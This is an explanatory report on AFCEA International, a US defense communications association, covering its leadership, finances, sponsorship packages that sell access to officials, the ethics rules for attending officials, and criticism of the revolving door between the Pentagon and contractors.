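# AFCEA International and the Pentagon: access, influence and criticism

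## What AFCEA is, who runs it and who pays for it

AFCEA International is a US membership association for people who work on military communications, computing, cyber security and intelligence. Its members include military officers, civil servants and the companies that sell to them, and it mainly runs conferences where these groups meet. Defenders of such meetings say they help the military learn what technology exists, while critics of defense associations say the associations sell access. How convincing either view is depends first on who governs the association and where its money comes from.

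Military communicators and industrialists founded AFCEA in New York in 1946. They met at Fraunces Tavern, according to AFCEA's *From Legacy to Leadership* (2026). The founders included Maj. Gen. Harry Ingles, the Army's chief signal officer; David Sarnoff of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), a reserve brigadier general who became AFCEA's first president; the film producer Darryl F. Zanuck; and Fred Friendly, later president of CBS News. AFCEA says the war had taught them that good relations between government and industry in peacetime make for good communications in wartime.

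The new body absorbed what was left of two older societies of the Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch, and called itself the Army Signal Association. It became the Armed Forces Communications Association in 1947, when the armed services were unified. It added "and Electronics" in 1954, and in 2018 the board adopted the present name, AFCEA International. Americans serving with NATO and US headquarters started the first European chapters, in Paris in 1952 and London in 1954. US companies later wanted a regular symposium in Brussels, which led AFCEA to open an office there in 1982.

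AFCEA's *Empowering Innovation. Connecting Leaders. Advancing Global Security* (2026), a brochure for prospective members, lists more than 30,000 individual members, over 1,700 corporate members and about 140 chapters in some 30 countries. Chapters are local bodies, often near military bases, with their own officers, events, sponsors and accounts. The national organization runs the large events. WEST, in San Diego, covers the sea services, and the US Naval Institute co-sponsors it. TechNet Cyber meets in Baltimore, TechNet Augusta focuses on Army cyber operations, and TechNet Indo-Pacific meets in Honolulu. AFCEA also holds a classified Spring Intelligence Symposium.

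Government and military attendees pay no registration fee at these events. Companies pay, and the brochure offers them "brand exposure to key government buyers and decision-makers", along with speaking engagements and discounts on exhibits and sponsorship. The brochure is sales material, so it is much better evidence of what AFCEA thinks companies want than of what they get.

The association also publishes *SIGNAL*, a monthly magazine that began with news of the Signal Corps and now covers cyber security, space and AI. The magazine has a website, podcasts and webinars. AFCEA's *Eighty Years of Connection, Innovation and Mission* (2026) describes its reporting as credible and unbiased. AFCEA also sells advertising space in the magazine. Its *2026 Media Planner* (2026) offers advertisers webinars, an executive video series, print pages, partner emails and a podcast, and has a section on readers'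 "purchasing behavior".

### From a need to a contract

A purchase by the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War) usually starts with a need, such as when a command finds that its radios fail when an enemy jams them. Staff turn the need into a requirement, the military's formal statement of a capability that later purchases must meet. Senior officials approve the requirement and find money for it. Contracting staff then do market research to learn what industry can supply. They publish requests for information, hold briefings for companies, talk to individual firms and look at products. The government then asks for bids, compares them against announced criteria, and signs a contract.

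In practice, officials often look at the market while a requirement is still in draft, and they may change the draft once they know what is on offer. Companies therefore have a better chance of influencing what the military asks for if they reach officials before the call for bids goes out, after which they can mostly only respond to it.

AFCEA's events come early in this sequence. The association's tax return, as reproduced in Cause IQ's *Program areas at AFCEA*, describes them as forums for discussing the "needs and future requirements of the armed forces" in technology. AFCEA now does some of this work at the Pentagon's request. In its anniversary article, it said it was supporting the Pentagon's research and engineering office with a series of events on future networks, data and AI. It also said it was adding more classified sessions, where agencies can present needs they cannot discuss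 in public.

### Among the defense associations

Several other American associations do similar work, and critics often treat them as one class. The Association of the United States Army (AUSA) focuses on a single service. The National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) covers the defense industry at large. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA) covers the intelligence agencies and their contractors, and the United States Geospatial Intelligence Foundation (USGIF) covers the narrower field of satellite imagery and mapping. AFCEA covers information technology in the broad sense, across all the services and agencies. It overlaps most visibly with INSA, and the two run the annual Intelligence and National Security Summit together.

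AFCEA is a 501(c)(6) organization, a tax-exempt business league that may promote its members' common business interests but may not distribute profits. AUSA has charitable status, so donors can deduct their gifts from tax. AUSA is also much richer. *Association Of The United State Army Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax returns, shows revenue of $50.9 million for the year to June 2025 and net assets of $127.8 million. AFCEA had net assets of $11.6 million at its last filing, so a bad year for conferences would be more serious for AFCEA than for AUSA.

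The two groups look more alike in their boards. GovCon Wire's *Christopher Kubasik, Ted Colbert Nominated to AUSA Board* identified AUSA's chair, Phebe Novakovic, as chairman and chief executive of General Dynamics. It also named a retired sergeant major and the heads of Bell and AM General as directors.

Whether serving officials sit on such boards is disputed, because an official who does so helps govern a body that contractors fund. The journalist Tim Shorrock raised the issue in his 2008 book *Spies for Hire*. An excerpt he later put online, *The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA)* (Shorrock, 2013), lists the officials on INSA's board in September 2007, including two from the CIA and others from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. INSA's director told him that board members served in a personal capacity. Shorrock wrote that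 the boards of AFCEA, NDIA and USGIF, by contrast, were made up only of corporate executives, though government agencies could join as members.

That description no longer fits AFCEA exactly. The executive committee that AFCEA (2021) announced included a member of the German defense ministry's information staff. The appointees in AFCEA (2024) included people from Angelo State University, the University of Tulsa and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. AFCEA (2025) named Tim Martin, a section chief at the Internal Revenue Service, to the board to represent the regional vice presidents who oversee the chapters.

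These exceptions are few. The 2025 announcement named twenty people to the new classes of the board and its executive committee. Seventeen worked for companies, among them Google, IBM, Leidos, Booz Allen Hamilton and Peraton. The other three came from a university, a German chapter and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. None was a serving Pentagon official. Shorrock's "only" is therefore out of date, but his contrast still holds on the point that concerned him, because AFCEA's recent appointments put no one on the board who buys for the US military or the intelligence agencies.

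### Presidents, chairs and a retired flag officer

Siviq's *Armed Forces Communications And*, a machine-readable copy of AFCEA's tax return for the year to September 2024, lists 101 voting directors, 63 employees and about 1,900 volunteers. Directors sign a conflict-of-interest statement every year, and any director with a conflict must resign or stay out of the vote. Because the board is so large, the officers and the executive committee matter more than the full list of directors.

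AFCEA's last two presidents had both held the same Army job. Susan Lawrence enlisted in the Women's Army Corps in 1972, rose to lieutenant general, and in March 2011 became the Army's chief information officer, responsible for its networks and computing. After leaving the Army, she was a senior vice president in Booz Allen Hamilton's defense business and then a managing director at Accenture Federal Services, according to SANS Institute's *Susan Lawrence, USA (Ret.)*. Both firms sell consulting and technology services to the government. She was on AFCEA's board by the time of its 2014 tax return. The board elected her vice chair in June 2021, while she led Accenture's work for the armed services, and she became AFCEA's president in January 2022. She retired as president in 2026 but remains on the board as a permanent director, according to AFCEA's announcement.

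Her successor, Bruce Crawford, retired as the Army's chief information officer in 2020 after 34 years in uniform. His official AFCEA biography, *Lt. Gen. Bruce T. Crawford, USA (Ret.)*, gives his later titles, including senior vice president for "Strategic Development, Growth and Sales", but omits his employer. It was evidently Jacobs, an engineering and consulting company that works for the government. AFCEA's notice of his appointment mentions leadership roles at Jacobs Solutions, and the 2021 list of the executive committee also places him there. He became vice chair of AFCEA in May 2025 and president in June 2026. He has also sat on the board of Comtech Telecommunications.

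The chairs, who are volunteers, have come straight from the suppliers:

| Post | Holder | Employer at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chair until June 2021 | DeEtte Gray | CACI International |
| Chair, 2021–2024 | Lt. Gen. William Bender, retired | Leidos |
| Chair from June 2024 | Tamara Greenspan | Oracle |
| Vice chair, 2024–2025 | Maj. Gen. Garrett Yee, retired | General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT) |

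Bender was the Air Force's chief information officer from 2014 to 2017. At Leidos, his title covered strategic accounts and government relations. According to the 2025 announcement, Greenspan led a team at Oracle that develops relationships with federal customers in the United States and Canada.

AFCEA made military rank a condition for at least one paid post. When Lt. Gen. John Dubia retired as executive vice president for defense, in 2014 or earlier, AFCEA announced a search for "a retired flag officer", meaning a former general or admiral, to replace him. The notice praised Dubia for bringing the perspective of an operator, the kind of person AFCEA says it supports. A retired general also brings Pentagon contacts, which the notice does not mention. The careers described above fit either reason for hiring one. They show that AFCEA draws its leaders from former military buyers and users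 of technology and from the firms that supply it, but not that any of these people steered a purchase.

None of this amounts to lobbying in the usual sense, and there is little sign that AFCEA lobbies on its own account. As a business league it is allowed to lobby, but its return for the year to September 2014, in Siviq's *Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association International*, has a zero under lobbying fees, and its 2024 return shows no such expense. Both copies carry the entry "In-house lobbying only: Yes", which probably answers a question on the tax form about whether the organization spent no more than $2,000 on lobbying by its own staff. If so, "yes" means almost none. Tax returns are not lobbying disclosures, so some doubt remains. AFCEA's brochure does not list lobbying among the services it offers members. The closest it comes is a set of committees that write white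 papers and advise on events.

### The accounts

AFCEA's latest tax return, for the year to September 2024, shows revenue of $26.1 million and expenses of $25.0 million, according to ProPublica's *Armed Forces Communications And Electronics Association*. Program services brought in $23.7 million, or 90.8% of revenue, and most of the rest came from investments and the sale of assets. AFCEA received no donations. Lawrence was paid $822,696 as president, plus $28,512 in other compensation. By Siviq's comparison, that is more than the top officer earned at 97% of nonprofits of similar size. It is also close to the total package of AUSA's president, who ran an organization with nearly twice the revenue.

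"Program services" is the tax form's term for income from the activities for which an organization exists. For AFCEA, these are about fifteen national events a year, its publications and its membership services. The 90.8% therefore includes exhibit fees, sponsorship, tickets, advertising and dues, some of them paid by individual members, so it is not the share that contractors pay for access.

AFCEA spent $11.4 million on conferences and meetings in 2024, or 46% of all its expenses. Its best-paid contractor, J. Spargo & Associates, received $2.8 million for managing exhibits, sponsors and registration. Events are clearly the center of the business, though the spending figures don't show how much each event earned.

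These accounts also don't cover the whole network, because chapters can file their own returns. According to Siviq's copy of its return, the Bethesda chapter, outside Washington, took in $758,175 from its programs in 2016. A company's payment to a chapter for a local lunch or symposium may never appear in the national accounts.

AFCEA's revenue has twice fallen steeply. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from ProPublica.

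| Year to September | Revenue | Program services | Surplus or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 0.1 |
| 2013 | 14.4 | 13.1 | −2.5 |
| 2014 | 14.3 | 13.5 | −3.8 |
| 2019 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 0.2 |
| 2020 | 13.0 | 11.6 | −1.5 |
| 2021 | 12.8 | 10.4 | 0.3 |
| 2022 | 22.4 | 21.1 | 3.0 |
| 2023 | 20.6 | 19.3 | −2.4 |
| 2024 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 1.1 |

The pandemic caused the second fall by stopping the conferences. AFCEA says *SIGNAL*'s webinars continued and added "significantly to AFCEA's coffers". Even with that help, program income in 2021 was 41% below its 2019 level, which gives a rough idea of how much of it depends on in-person events.

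The first fall, of $8.1 million, is harder to explain, but federal travel limits were probably part of the cause. In May 2012 the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to cut their travel spending in the coming fiscal year to 30% below its 2010 level, and to get senior approval for expensive conferences. Automatic cuts across the federal budget followed in March 2013. The timing fits, because AFCEA's bad year ran from October 2012 to September 2013. The accounts contain no explanation for the drop, though, and it is not known how much of it the limits caused.

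These two episodes do not establish that companies pay for the presence of officials, although AFCEA's income fell both times officials stayed away. During the pandemic, exhibitors stayed away too. The year 2013 is a better test, because the travel limits applied to officials but not to companies. If officials already got in free at that time, their absence would have cost AFCEA little in admission fees, and most of the loss must have come from companies that stayed away or from events that AFCEA dropped. But the budget cuts also threatened contractors' sales, and a firm that expects fewer orders may cut its marketing whether or not officials attend. Separating the two explanations would require the exhibit and sponsorship income of each event and the number of officials who came.

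## The case for the forum, and the rules officials attend under

The main argument for forums like AFCEA's is that officials and companies are more likely to avoid mistakes if they talk while a requirement is still in draft. An official who does not know what industry can build may write a requirement that no company can meet, or one that rules out a cheaper product already on sale. A company that does not know what the military needs may spend its research money on the wrong thing.

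Federal guidance supports early contact of this kind. In *Is a Defense Contractor Knocking on Your Door?*, the Navy attorney Libbi Finelsen writes that the Pentagon sees contractors as its best source of information when it plans purchases and studies the market. She cites the 2011 "Myth-Busting" memo, in which Daniel Gordon, then the head of federal procurement policy, tried to correct officials' belief that the rules forbade most contact with suppliers. Finelsen describes the law as of around 2021. The government has since rewritten the Federal Acquisition Regulation, its main rulebook for purchases, so some details may have changed.

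Military commands give similar reasons for going to AFCEA's events. In DVIDS's *NAVWAR Highlights Readiness and Sailor Self-Sufficiency as Top Priorities at 2026 WEST*, the Navy command that develops information warfare systems says it is committed to "maintaining an open dialogue" with industry. Naval Information Forces also attended the February 2026 conference, and its spokesman Rodriguez (2026), in *NAVIFOR Showcases Information Warfare Dominance at AFCEA WEST 2026*, described the Navy's pavilion there as a hub where the military, industry and academia could work together. Both sources are press releases, so they explain why the commands went but are weak evidence that the conversations improved any requirement.

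An open event can also be fairer than private meetings. At an "industry day", a briefing that the government announces in advance, every company hears the same presentation and answers at the same time. Finelsen points out that a company in a one-on-one meeting may get special access, or appear to, especially if it sends a former official. But few companies will describe a secret design in front of competitors, so she sees a use for both formats.

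AFCEA's conferences are less open than an industry day because companies pay to attend, though the fees are modest. AFCEA NOVA, the Northern Virginia chapter, charged industry guests $85 to $105 for a lunch with a keynote speaker in April 2026. For a classified event that spring, AFCEA charged companies $300 to $405 per person, or $150 to $200 if they were small-business members. Clearances are a bigger obstacle than price. Everyone at the classified event needed a Top Secret clearance with access to two further categories of intelligence, which people at a company new to defense are unlikely to have.

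AFCEA has also argued that associations should run these conferences because the government does it badly. It made this case in *It’s Time to Get Government out of the Conference Business*, written after revelations of lavish spending on meetings at the Internal Revenue Service. AFCEA argued that officials who organize a conference once in a while never learn the travel and gift rules properly, whereas an association does the work all the time, signs the contracts and bears the loss if an event fails. It added that officials can still influence the program as much as they like. AFCEA stood to gain business from this advice, but its point about financial risk is sound. However, the cost moves to the companies that pay to attend and exhibit, and they expect something in return.

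### Former officers as translators

The case for forums rests partly on the experience of the people who run them. In her farewell column, *President's Commentary*, Lawrence said that the Army posts she and her successor had both held "shape judgment" and teach respect for collaboration with industry. On this view, a retired general who has run Army networks and then worked for a supplier can explain the military and industry to each other.

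The best evidence for it comes from *Effects of Certain Ethics Requirements on DOD Hiring, Retention, and Operations* (Levine, Barna and colleagues, 2024), a study that Congress ordered and the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses carried out. The study covers former Pentagon officials in general, not AFCEA's leaders. Interviewees told the researchers that former officials act as a "translator" for companies new to defense, explaining whom to contact, what the military's language means and how to adapt a product to military use. The interviewees said large contractors would do business with the Pentagon anyway, but many newcomers would probably never get in without such help.

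That is a reasonable account of how a small company gets started, but it relies heavily on people who do this work or may want to. The study also doesn't compare newcomers who hired a former official with those who did not. If the interviewees are right, the practice also harms competition, because a small company that cannot afford to hire a former official is at a disadvantage against one that can.

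### A general accepts an invitation

A hypothetical case shows how the ethics rules work. AFCEA invites a two-star Army general, who commands a network organization, to give the keynote at a conference that companies sponsor. Lunch with the audience is free. One sponsor, which sells network equipment, also invites the general to a private dinner that evening. The guests will include a three-star general who retired from the Army 18 months ago and now works for the sponsor.

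Under the executive branch's gift regulation, free admission to an event, including a meal served to everyone there, is not a gift on the day an official speaks at it for the government. Officials in the audience can usually accept free admission too. The Military Officers Association of America's *DoD Attendee Guidance* quotes Pentagon guidance from February 2025, under which attending an event that is free and open to all Pentagon personnel is not a gift and needs no legal opinion.

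For an invitation-only event, however, an official needs written approval first if the offer comes because of their position or from a "prohibited source", such as a company that does business with the Pentagon. Under the DoD Standards of Conduct Office's *Widely-Attended Gathering Request* (2017), a supervisor must consult an ethics counselor and find that the official's attendance serves the Pentagon's interest. The event must also be a "widely attended gathering", which Patrick Space Force Base's *Widely Attended Gathering (WAG) Questionnaire* (2025) defines as one likely to draw a significant number of people from various sectors. A host cannot decide for itself that its event qualifies. AFCEA NOVA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says only that the chapter has made a "good-faith effort" to meet the test, and recommends that officials get written authorization.

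The dinner probably fails this test, because a dozen guests at a supplier's table are not a widely attended gathering. The meal would also cost more than the $20 that officials may generally accept from one source on one occasion, so the general should decline or pay. The answer could change if AFCEA hosted the dinner for all the day's speakers, even if the same executives attended, because the regulation treats a separate meal that the event's sponsor hosts for speakers as part of their free attendance.

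The gift rules limit what the general may accept, but not what a company may pay AFCEA to be at an event where the general speaks. Federal News Network says organizers prefer this arrangement because charging sponsors is easier and more profitable than getting officials' agencies to pay a few hundred dollars each.

#### Endorsement and support

The general may not endorse AFCEA or the sponsor, even by implication. Finelsen warns officials to consult a lawyer before letting a company photograph them, because the company can use the pictures in its advertising. The Army relies partly on disclaimers to avoid implied endorsement. A 2025 AFCEA event page carried a notice that the Army does not endorse AFCEA or any other outside organization taking part.

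A disclaimer does not remove the prestige that a general's presence gives an event. The Pentagon acknowledged this when its spokesman said in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2025) that the department had begun to vet outside events because it did not want to lend its "name and credibility" to the wrong hosts.

The general's command may also want to lend staff and equipment or co-sponsor the event. The Pentagon's Joint Ethics Regulation has long set conditions for such help. A command that supports one association's event should be willing to support comparable events by similar groups, and co-sponsorship requires a written agreement. AFCEA itself has urged officials to demand an agreement that specifies who controls the program, who pays and who bears the risk.

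According to the Department of the Navy's *Approval for the Western Conference and Exposition 2015* (2015), the Navy Secretary let the Marine Corps accept a gift from AFCEA, which waived the cost of the Marines' booth at WEST. The limits on personal gifts did not apply because the gift went to the service, not to an officer. An association can thus use companies' money to bring in the military exhibitors those companies want to meet.

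#### Talking to companies before a competition

Suppose the general's command is about to buy network equipment and the sponsor is likely to bid. The general must treat suppliers impartially, which according to Finelsen means that an official who meets one company must be ready to meet others. If the general tells one company something that would directly affect its proposal, the command must give every potential bidder the same information in good time. Passing on a rival's prices or the evaluators' rankings can be a crime under the Procurement Integrity Act, punishable by up to five years in prison. Once the competition is under way, Finelsen advises some officials to avoid bidders altogether, because even an innocent meeting can give a losing company grounds for a protest.

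Her safeguards suit scheduled meetings, where the company submits an agenda and a lawyer checks who is coming and what contracts they hold, and may sit in. A conversation over coffee at a conference has none of these safeguards. The secrecy rules are also least useful before a competition exists, which is when companies have the most influence. There are no bids or rankings to leak yet, and an official who asks a supplier what is technically possible is doing what the guidance recommends.

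#### The retired general at the table

Several laws restrict what former officials may do for an employer, but none stops a retired three-star officer from attending the conference or talking to old friends.

| Restriction | Who it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| No representing a company to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that the person worked on | Former officers and civilian officials | For the life of the matter |
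| The same, for a specific matter under the person's official responsibility in the last year of service | Former officers and civilian officials | Two years |
| No representing a company to the person's former agency to influence official action | Generals, admirals and senior civilians | One year |
| No lobbying of senior Pentagon officials | Three- and four-star officers and top civilians | Two years |
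| The same | One- and two-star officers and their civilian equivalents | One year |

After 18 months, the retired general's one-year ban on representing the company to the Army has ended, but the two-year lobbying ban has not, so a pitch to the serving general at dinner could break the law, depending on the subject. The lobbying ban, section 1045 of the defense authorization act for 2018, covers four categories of communication and has nineteen exceptions. Levine and colleagues found that former officials had trouble understanding it.

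The rules mostly allow work behind the scenes. The retired general may tell the sponsor's sales team what the Army worries about and whom to call, as long as someone else makes the contact. Section 1045 restricts background help with lobbying, but the Pentagon reads this as covering only lobbying of other agencies. Levine and colleagues think the limit on background help does little to prevent improper influence and could deprive the government of useful expertise. They also found that well under 1% of retired senior officials were registered lobbyists for the hundred largest contractors, though about a quarter worked for those companies. The low share of registered lobbyists is weak evidence that the rest have no influence, because advising a colleague on how to sell to the Army does not by itself require registration.

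#### When advice becomes an advisory committee

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers groups that an agency sets up or uses to get advice or recommendations. It does not normally apply when a general finishes a conference speech and asks the audience what the Army should do about aging networks, even if thirty people answer. The audience has no fixed membership and gives no collective recommendation. Its members exchange information and speak for themselves.

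But if the general asked AFCEA to pick ten executives to meet every month and agree on recommendations for the command, that group could count as an advisory committee, which needs a charter, balanced membership, public notice of its meetings and records open to inspection. A paper that an AFCEA committee writes on its own initiative probably falls outside the act. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court read the word "utilized" narrowly and held that the act did not cover an American Bar Association committee that advised on judicial nominees. Companies can therefore give a good deal of collective advice through a private association without public notice or a public record.

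### Permission to attend

Officials must follow the ethics rules and also get permission to attend. For years the Pentagon's main concern in granting permission was cost. The Navy's approval for the WEST conference in 2015 allowed at most 129 people to attend on paid travel, capped travel and exhibit costs at $180,000 and required a list of travelers by name. Local staff could attend if it cost the government nothing.

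Government Executive (2015) reported that the Pentagon's inspector general found the department's account of its fiscal 2013 conference spending incomplete or inaccurate. For five of the eight conferences reviewed, his staff could not check travel estimates against actual costs because no one had been required to keep a list of travelers. The inspector general recommended better records, and the Pentagon agreed. The finding concerns the Pentagon's bookkeeping, not AFCEA. No inspector general or Government Accountability Office finding specifically about an AFCEA-run conference appears to be public.

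In 2025 the concern shifted to who was hosting. That July, after withdrawing officials from the Aspen Security Forum, the Pentagon began vetting every outside event its officials were invited to. Bertuca (2025) reports in *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events* that it wanted to avoid hosts that "run counter to the values of this administration". In September its public affairs office refused to let senior Army officials speak at the trade publication Defense News's conference, according to Inside Defense's *Army officials pull out of Defense News conference after 'disapproval' from OSD*.

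Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then set standing rules in a September 15 memo. He complained that past appearances had tended to "canalize toward certain types of institutions", Axios reported, and told officials to favor broad audiences and hosts who behave professionally. The memo worried some in industry. Harici's *Pentagon tightens rules for officials speaking at think tank events*, citing Politico, quotes an NDIA chapter president on the need for regular face-to-face contact.

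The rules cover events like AFCEA's. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Implementation of Department of the Navy Guidance on Marine Corps Personnel Participation* (2025) applies them to "mere attendance" at an outside event as well as to speaking, and lists industry groups as possible hosts. A two-star Marine general needs approval from a more senior general or civilian executive in the chain of command, and must submit a written analysis of the benefits. Ethics review is a separate step. Events hosted by the Pentagon are exempt, which gives commands a reason to run their own industry days, though AFCEA had urged the opposite.

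The services have sometimes issued a single approval for attendance at an event. The U.S. Navy's *External Engagements Approval for the 38th Annual Surface Navy Association* (2026) covered all Navy Department attendees, including speakers, at that association's January symposium, and the Navy told them not to submit individual requests. The Navy gave a similar approval for the Navy League's April exposition but excluded admirals and senior civilians who report directly to the Navy Secretary. AFCEA hosted neither event, but both hosts are close counterparts.

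AFCEA's own events kept their military speakers throughout. Army leaders discussed a new command-and-control system at TechNet Augusta in August 2025, a month after the vetting began, according to AFCEA's *TechNet Augusta 2025 Coverage* (2025). Three days after Hegseth signed the memo, AFCEA and INSA opened their joint summit with a panel that included a major general (INSA, 2025). The summit came too soon to test the new rules, but later events were a better test. A vice admiral and several Navy commands took part in WEST in February 2026. GovEvents' *Reforming Acquisition for Strategic Advantage* listed Army and Pentagon acquisition officials for an AFCEA lunch in June. Two serving generals and the Army's acting chief information officer were at TechNet Augusta in August, according to the U.S. Army's *NETCOM showcases capabilities at TechNet Augusta 2026*.

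No refusal of a request to take part in an AFCEA event appears to be public, although officers who were turned down would have little reason to announce it. The best-known withdrawals were from a policy forum and a news outlet's conference, where officials might face awkward questions about the administration. Trade conferences seem to have been less affected, though officials need more paperwork to attend than before.

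## The case against: paid access and former officers as go-betweens

Critics of defense associations argue that companies pay for contact with officials and that retired officers help arrange it. Very few of these critics write about AFCEA, and no audit, investigation or critical article devoted to it appears to be public. The strongest case against it therefore rests on AFCEA's own price lists and on criticism of similar organizations and of the revolving door, the movement of people between government posts and the companies that sell to government.

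### Europe: a meeting with the VIP of your choice

AFCEA's Brussels office publishes the most explicit terms. AFCEA Europe's *2026 Sponsorship & Exhibition Opportunities* covers three conferences. TechNet International, in Brussels, is for people from NATO and the European Union. TechNet Europe is in Berlin in 2026. TechNet Transatlantic is for American and allied commanders, and AFCEA's chapters on US bases help organize it. The prices below are what members pay for one event.

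| Package | Price | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibit | €4,950 | Six square meters of exhibit space, one conference pass |
| Gold | €10,400 | The same amount of space, two passes |
| Industry-led panel | €10,500 | A 45-minute session in the conference program |
| Sustaining partner | €18,025 | The gold benefits, plus an arranged meeting and a hearing for program ideas |
| Conference dinner (Berlin only) | €18,335 | A table for ten guests, with VIPs seated at it |

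A sustaining partner must take at least two events a year, and AFCEA Europe accepts no more than three partners. Two events cost a member €36,050, or €32,445 with the 10% discount for booking both together. The package includes an "arranged meeting with the speaker or VIP of your choice". AFCEA Europe also considers the partner's ideas for the year's program topics and may add one special benefit of the partner's choice.

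A sustaining partner pays €7,625 more per event than a gold sponsor for the same amount of exhibit space and the same chance to propose a talk. The extra money buys the meeting with an official, two more passes, a prime location and first choice of branding. Of these benefits, the meeting best fits the critics' charge. Most sponsors buy visibility, which an official can ignore, but a sustaining partner picks the official it wants to meet and AFCEA arranges the conversation.

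The industry-led panel lets the sponsoring company influence what the audience hears. The company proposes the topic, or takes one from AFCEA, and chooses up to four speakers. Technical staff from the military and government may earn continuing education credits for attending, so an official could get training credit for a session whose topic and speakers a supplier chose.

At the Berlin dinner, one sponsor fills a table with its own guests and gets "VIPs of the event seated at your table". US gift rules are less strict about a dinner that an event's host gives for its speakers than about a supplier's private dinner, so a company that sponsors AFCEA's dinner may get much the same conversation more easily.

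A sponsor may submit an abstract for a talk, but AFCEA Europe selects the talks, expects a speaker of suitable rank, and must approve panel topics and product demonstrations. These checks can keep out a bad sales pitch, but they do less to help a company that has not paid. At TechNet International, AFCEA Europe guarantees a speaking role only to sponsors and exhibitors whose abstracts it selects.

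AFCEA Europe also does not explain how it gets a speaker's agreement to an arranged meeting, and no account of such a meeting appears to be public. A Pentagon official who agreed to one would still have to treat competing suppliers impartially. American officers are most likely to be among the VIPs at TechNet Transatlantic, while many of the VIPs at the other two events work for NATO, the EU or European governments. The Brussels terms are not evidence that AFCEA's headquarters sells arranged meetings with Pentagon officials in the United States.

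### Baltimore and Augusta: booths, rooms and keynotes

Headquarters openly sells more conventional things, such as exhibit space. AFCEA's *Why Exhibit and Sponsor at TechNet Cyber in 2026?* quoted space at the June event in Baltimore at $60 per square foot for corporate members, $70 for non-members and $51 for member companies with fewer than 50 full-time employees. A corporate member's ten-by-ten-foot booth therefore cost $6,000, including one full conference pass and three exhibit-hall passes. AFCEA told exhibitors that the speakers "actively engage with industry participants on the exhibit floor".

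Companies can also rent a private room. AFCEA's *Exhibiting Opportunities* for TechNet Augusta in 2027 offers members one for demonstrations and meetings at $23,500. Open booths there cost members $68 per square foot. Unlike the European partner package, the rental does not include a meeting with officials, so the company has to persuade them to come.

AFCEA's *TechNet Cyber Supporting Partner Opportunities*, the sponsorship menu for Baltimore, comes closer to selling a place in the program. Its "Thought Leadership & Influence" category includes a panel, a theater session and a "Premier Keynote" that comes with a networking lunch. AFCEA does not publish a price for the keynote. It also does not make clear whether the sponsor supplies the speaker or puts its name on someone else's talk. Supplying the speaker would be more serious, because a keynote suggests that the organizers chose the speaker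 on merit. The word "influence" proves little by itself, since marketers use it for almost any effort to build a reputation.

Better evidence that companies pay for the presence of officials comes from another association's show. Military attendance at the Air & Space Forces Association's conference fell sharply in March 2025, after a presidential order limited federal travel. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that vendors pay a "hefty price" for booths in a hall where they can meet government customers, and called those meetings a main reason companies come. AFCEA also promotes its Baltimore event as a chance to meet government customers.

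### Sponsors' access behind closed doors

Sponsorship of AFCEA NOVA, the Northern Virginia chapter, includes an invitation to its Executive Roundtable each June, according to the chapter's *2026-2027 Sponsorship Opportunities*. High-level government speakers talk there off the record about "the challenges and realities of the DOD budget and marketspace". Sponsors also meet what the chapter calls "government VIPs".

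The roundtable is a stronger example for the critics than a booth in Baltimore. The main advantage of an industry day is that every company hears the same briefing, but a company that did not sponsor the chapter may never learn what officials said at the roundtable. Defenders can answer that people speak more frankly off the record, and that officials still may not give one bidder information that others lack. But that rule is weakest before a competition begins, when knowing which budgets are tight already helps a company. The roundtable's terms are the chapter's, not those of headquarters.

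The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) co-sponsors TECHINT 2026, an event at which companies can buy visibility, with AFCEA and the US MASINT Foundation. It is a two-day technical intelligence conference on defenses against directed-energy weapons, such as lasers. The event is classified Top Secret and closed to foreigners, but AFCEA's *Patron Opportunities* offers companies "brand visibility with top public and private sector leaders" there and a chance to "expand your footprint".

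The secrecy is easy to defend because agencies cannot discuss such weapons in public. That reason does less to justify the patron packages, since displaying a patron's logo does not help attendees understand laser weapons. The DIA disclaims any endorsement of AFCEA or other outside participants, but a patron still gains from association with an event that carries the agency's name, and outsiders cannot watch what happens inside.

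### Who pays, and where the money goes

AFCEA can point out that small companies pay less. The small-business rate for a booth in Baltimore was 15% below the ordinary member rate, and a small company could become a supporting partner there for $1,700. Chapters also run events for small companies. GovEvents' *AFCEA International* lists a June 2026 session in Fairfax, Virginia, where a consultant explained how changes in federal procurement would affect Pentagon purchases. But AFCEA Europe lists no small-business rate, and it sells its best access in its most expensive packages.

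The fees also pay for education and for the meetings themselves, which officials can mostly attend free. AFCEA NOVA says its event proceeds support the chapter and its education fund, which awards "thousands of dollars" a year in scholarships and grants. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the money enriches the organizers, but a company that sponsors a roundtable gets the same access to officials however its fee is spent.

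### Counting the revolving door

The second part of the critics' case concerns former officers who act as go-betweens. In 2018 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, published one of the best-known counts of former officials working for contractors. *Brass Parachutes* found 645 instances of earlier government service among the senior executives, directors and registered lobbyists of the 20 largest defense contractors. The number of people is smaller, because one lobbyist can work for several contractors. The 645 instances also include former members of Congress and their senior staff.

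POGO separately counted at least 380 senior Pentagon officials and military officers who had become lobbyists, directors, executives or consultants for defense contractors, a quarter of them at the five largest. Its database covers people who left the Pentagon in 2008 or later, held at least the rank of colonel or a civilian equivalent, and within two years joined an organization with a significant financial interest in the department's work. POGO relied on company websites, LinkedIn profiles and records requests, so it probably missed many people. It wrote that the vast majority of the people it found had broken no law.

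Nearly 90% of the 645 instances involved registered lobbyists. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Public Integrity and Anti-Corruption Laws* (2023), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a similar figure, 91%, as proof that contractors want former officials for their influence, not their expertise. Giorno's *The revolving door for military lobbyists is stronger than ever* reports that her staff found at least 672 former officials, officers and members of Congress at the top 20 defense companies in 2022.

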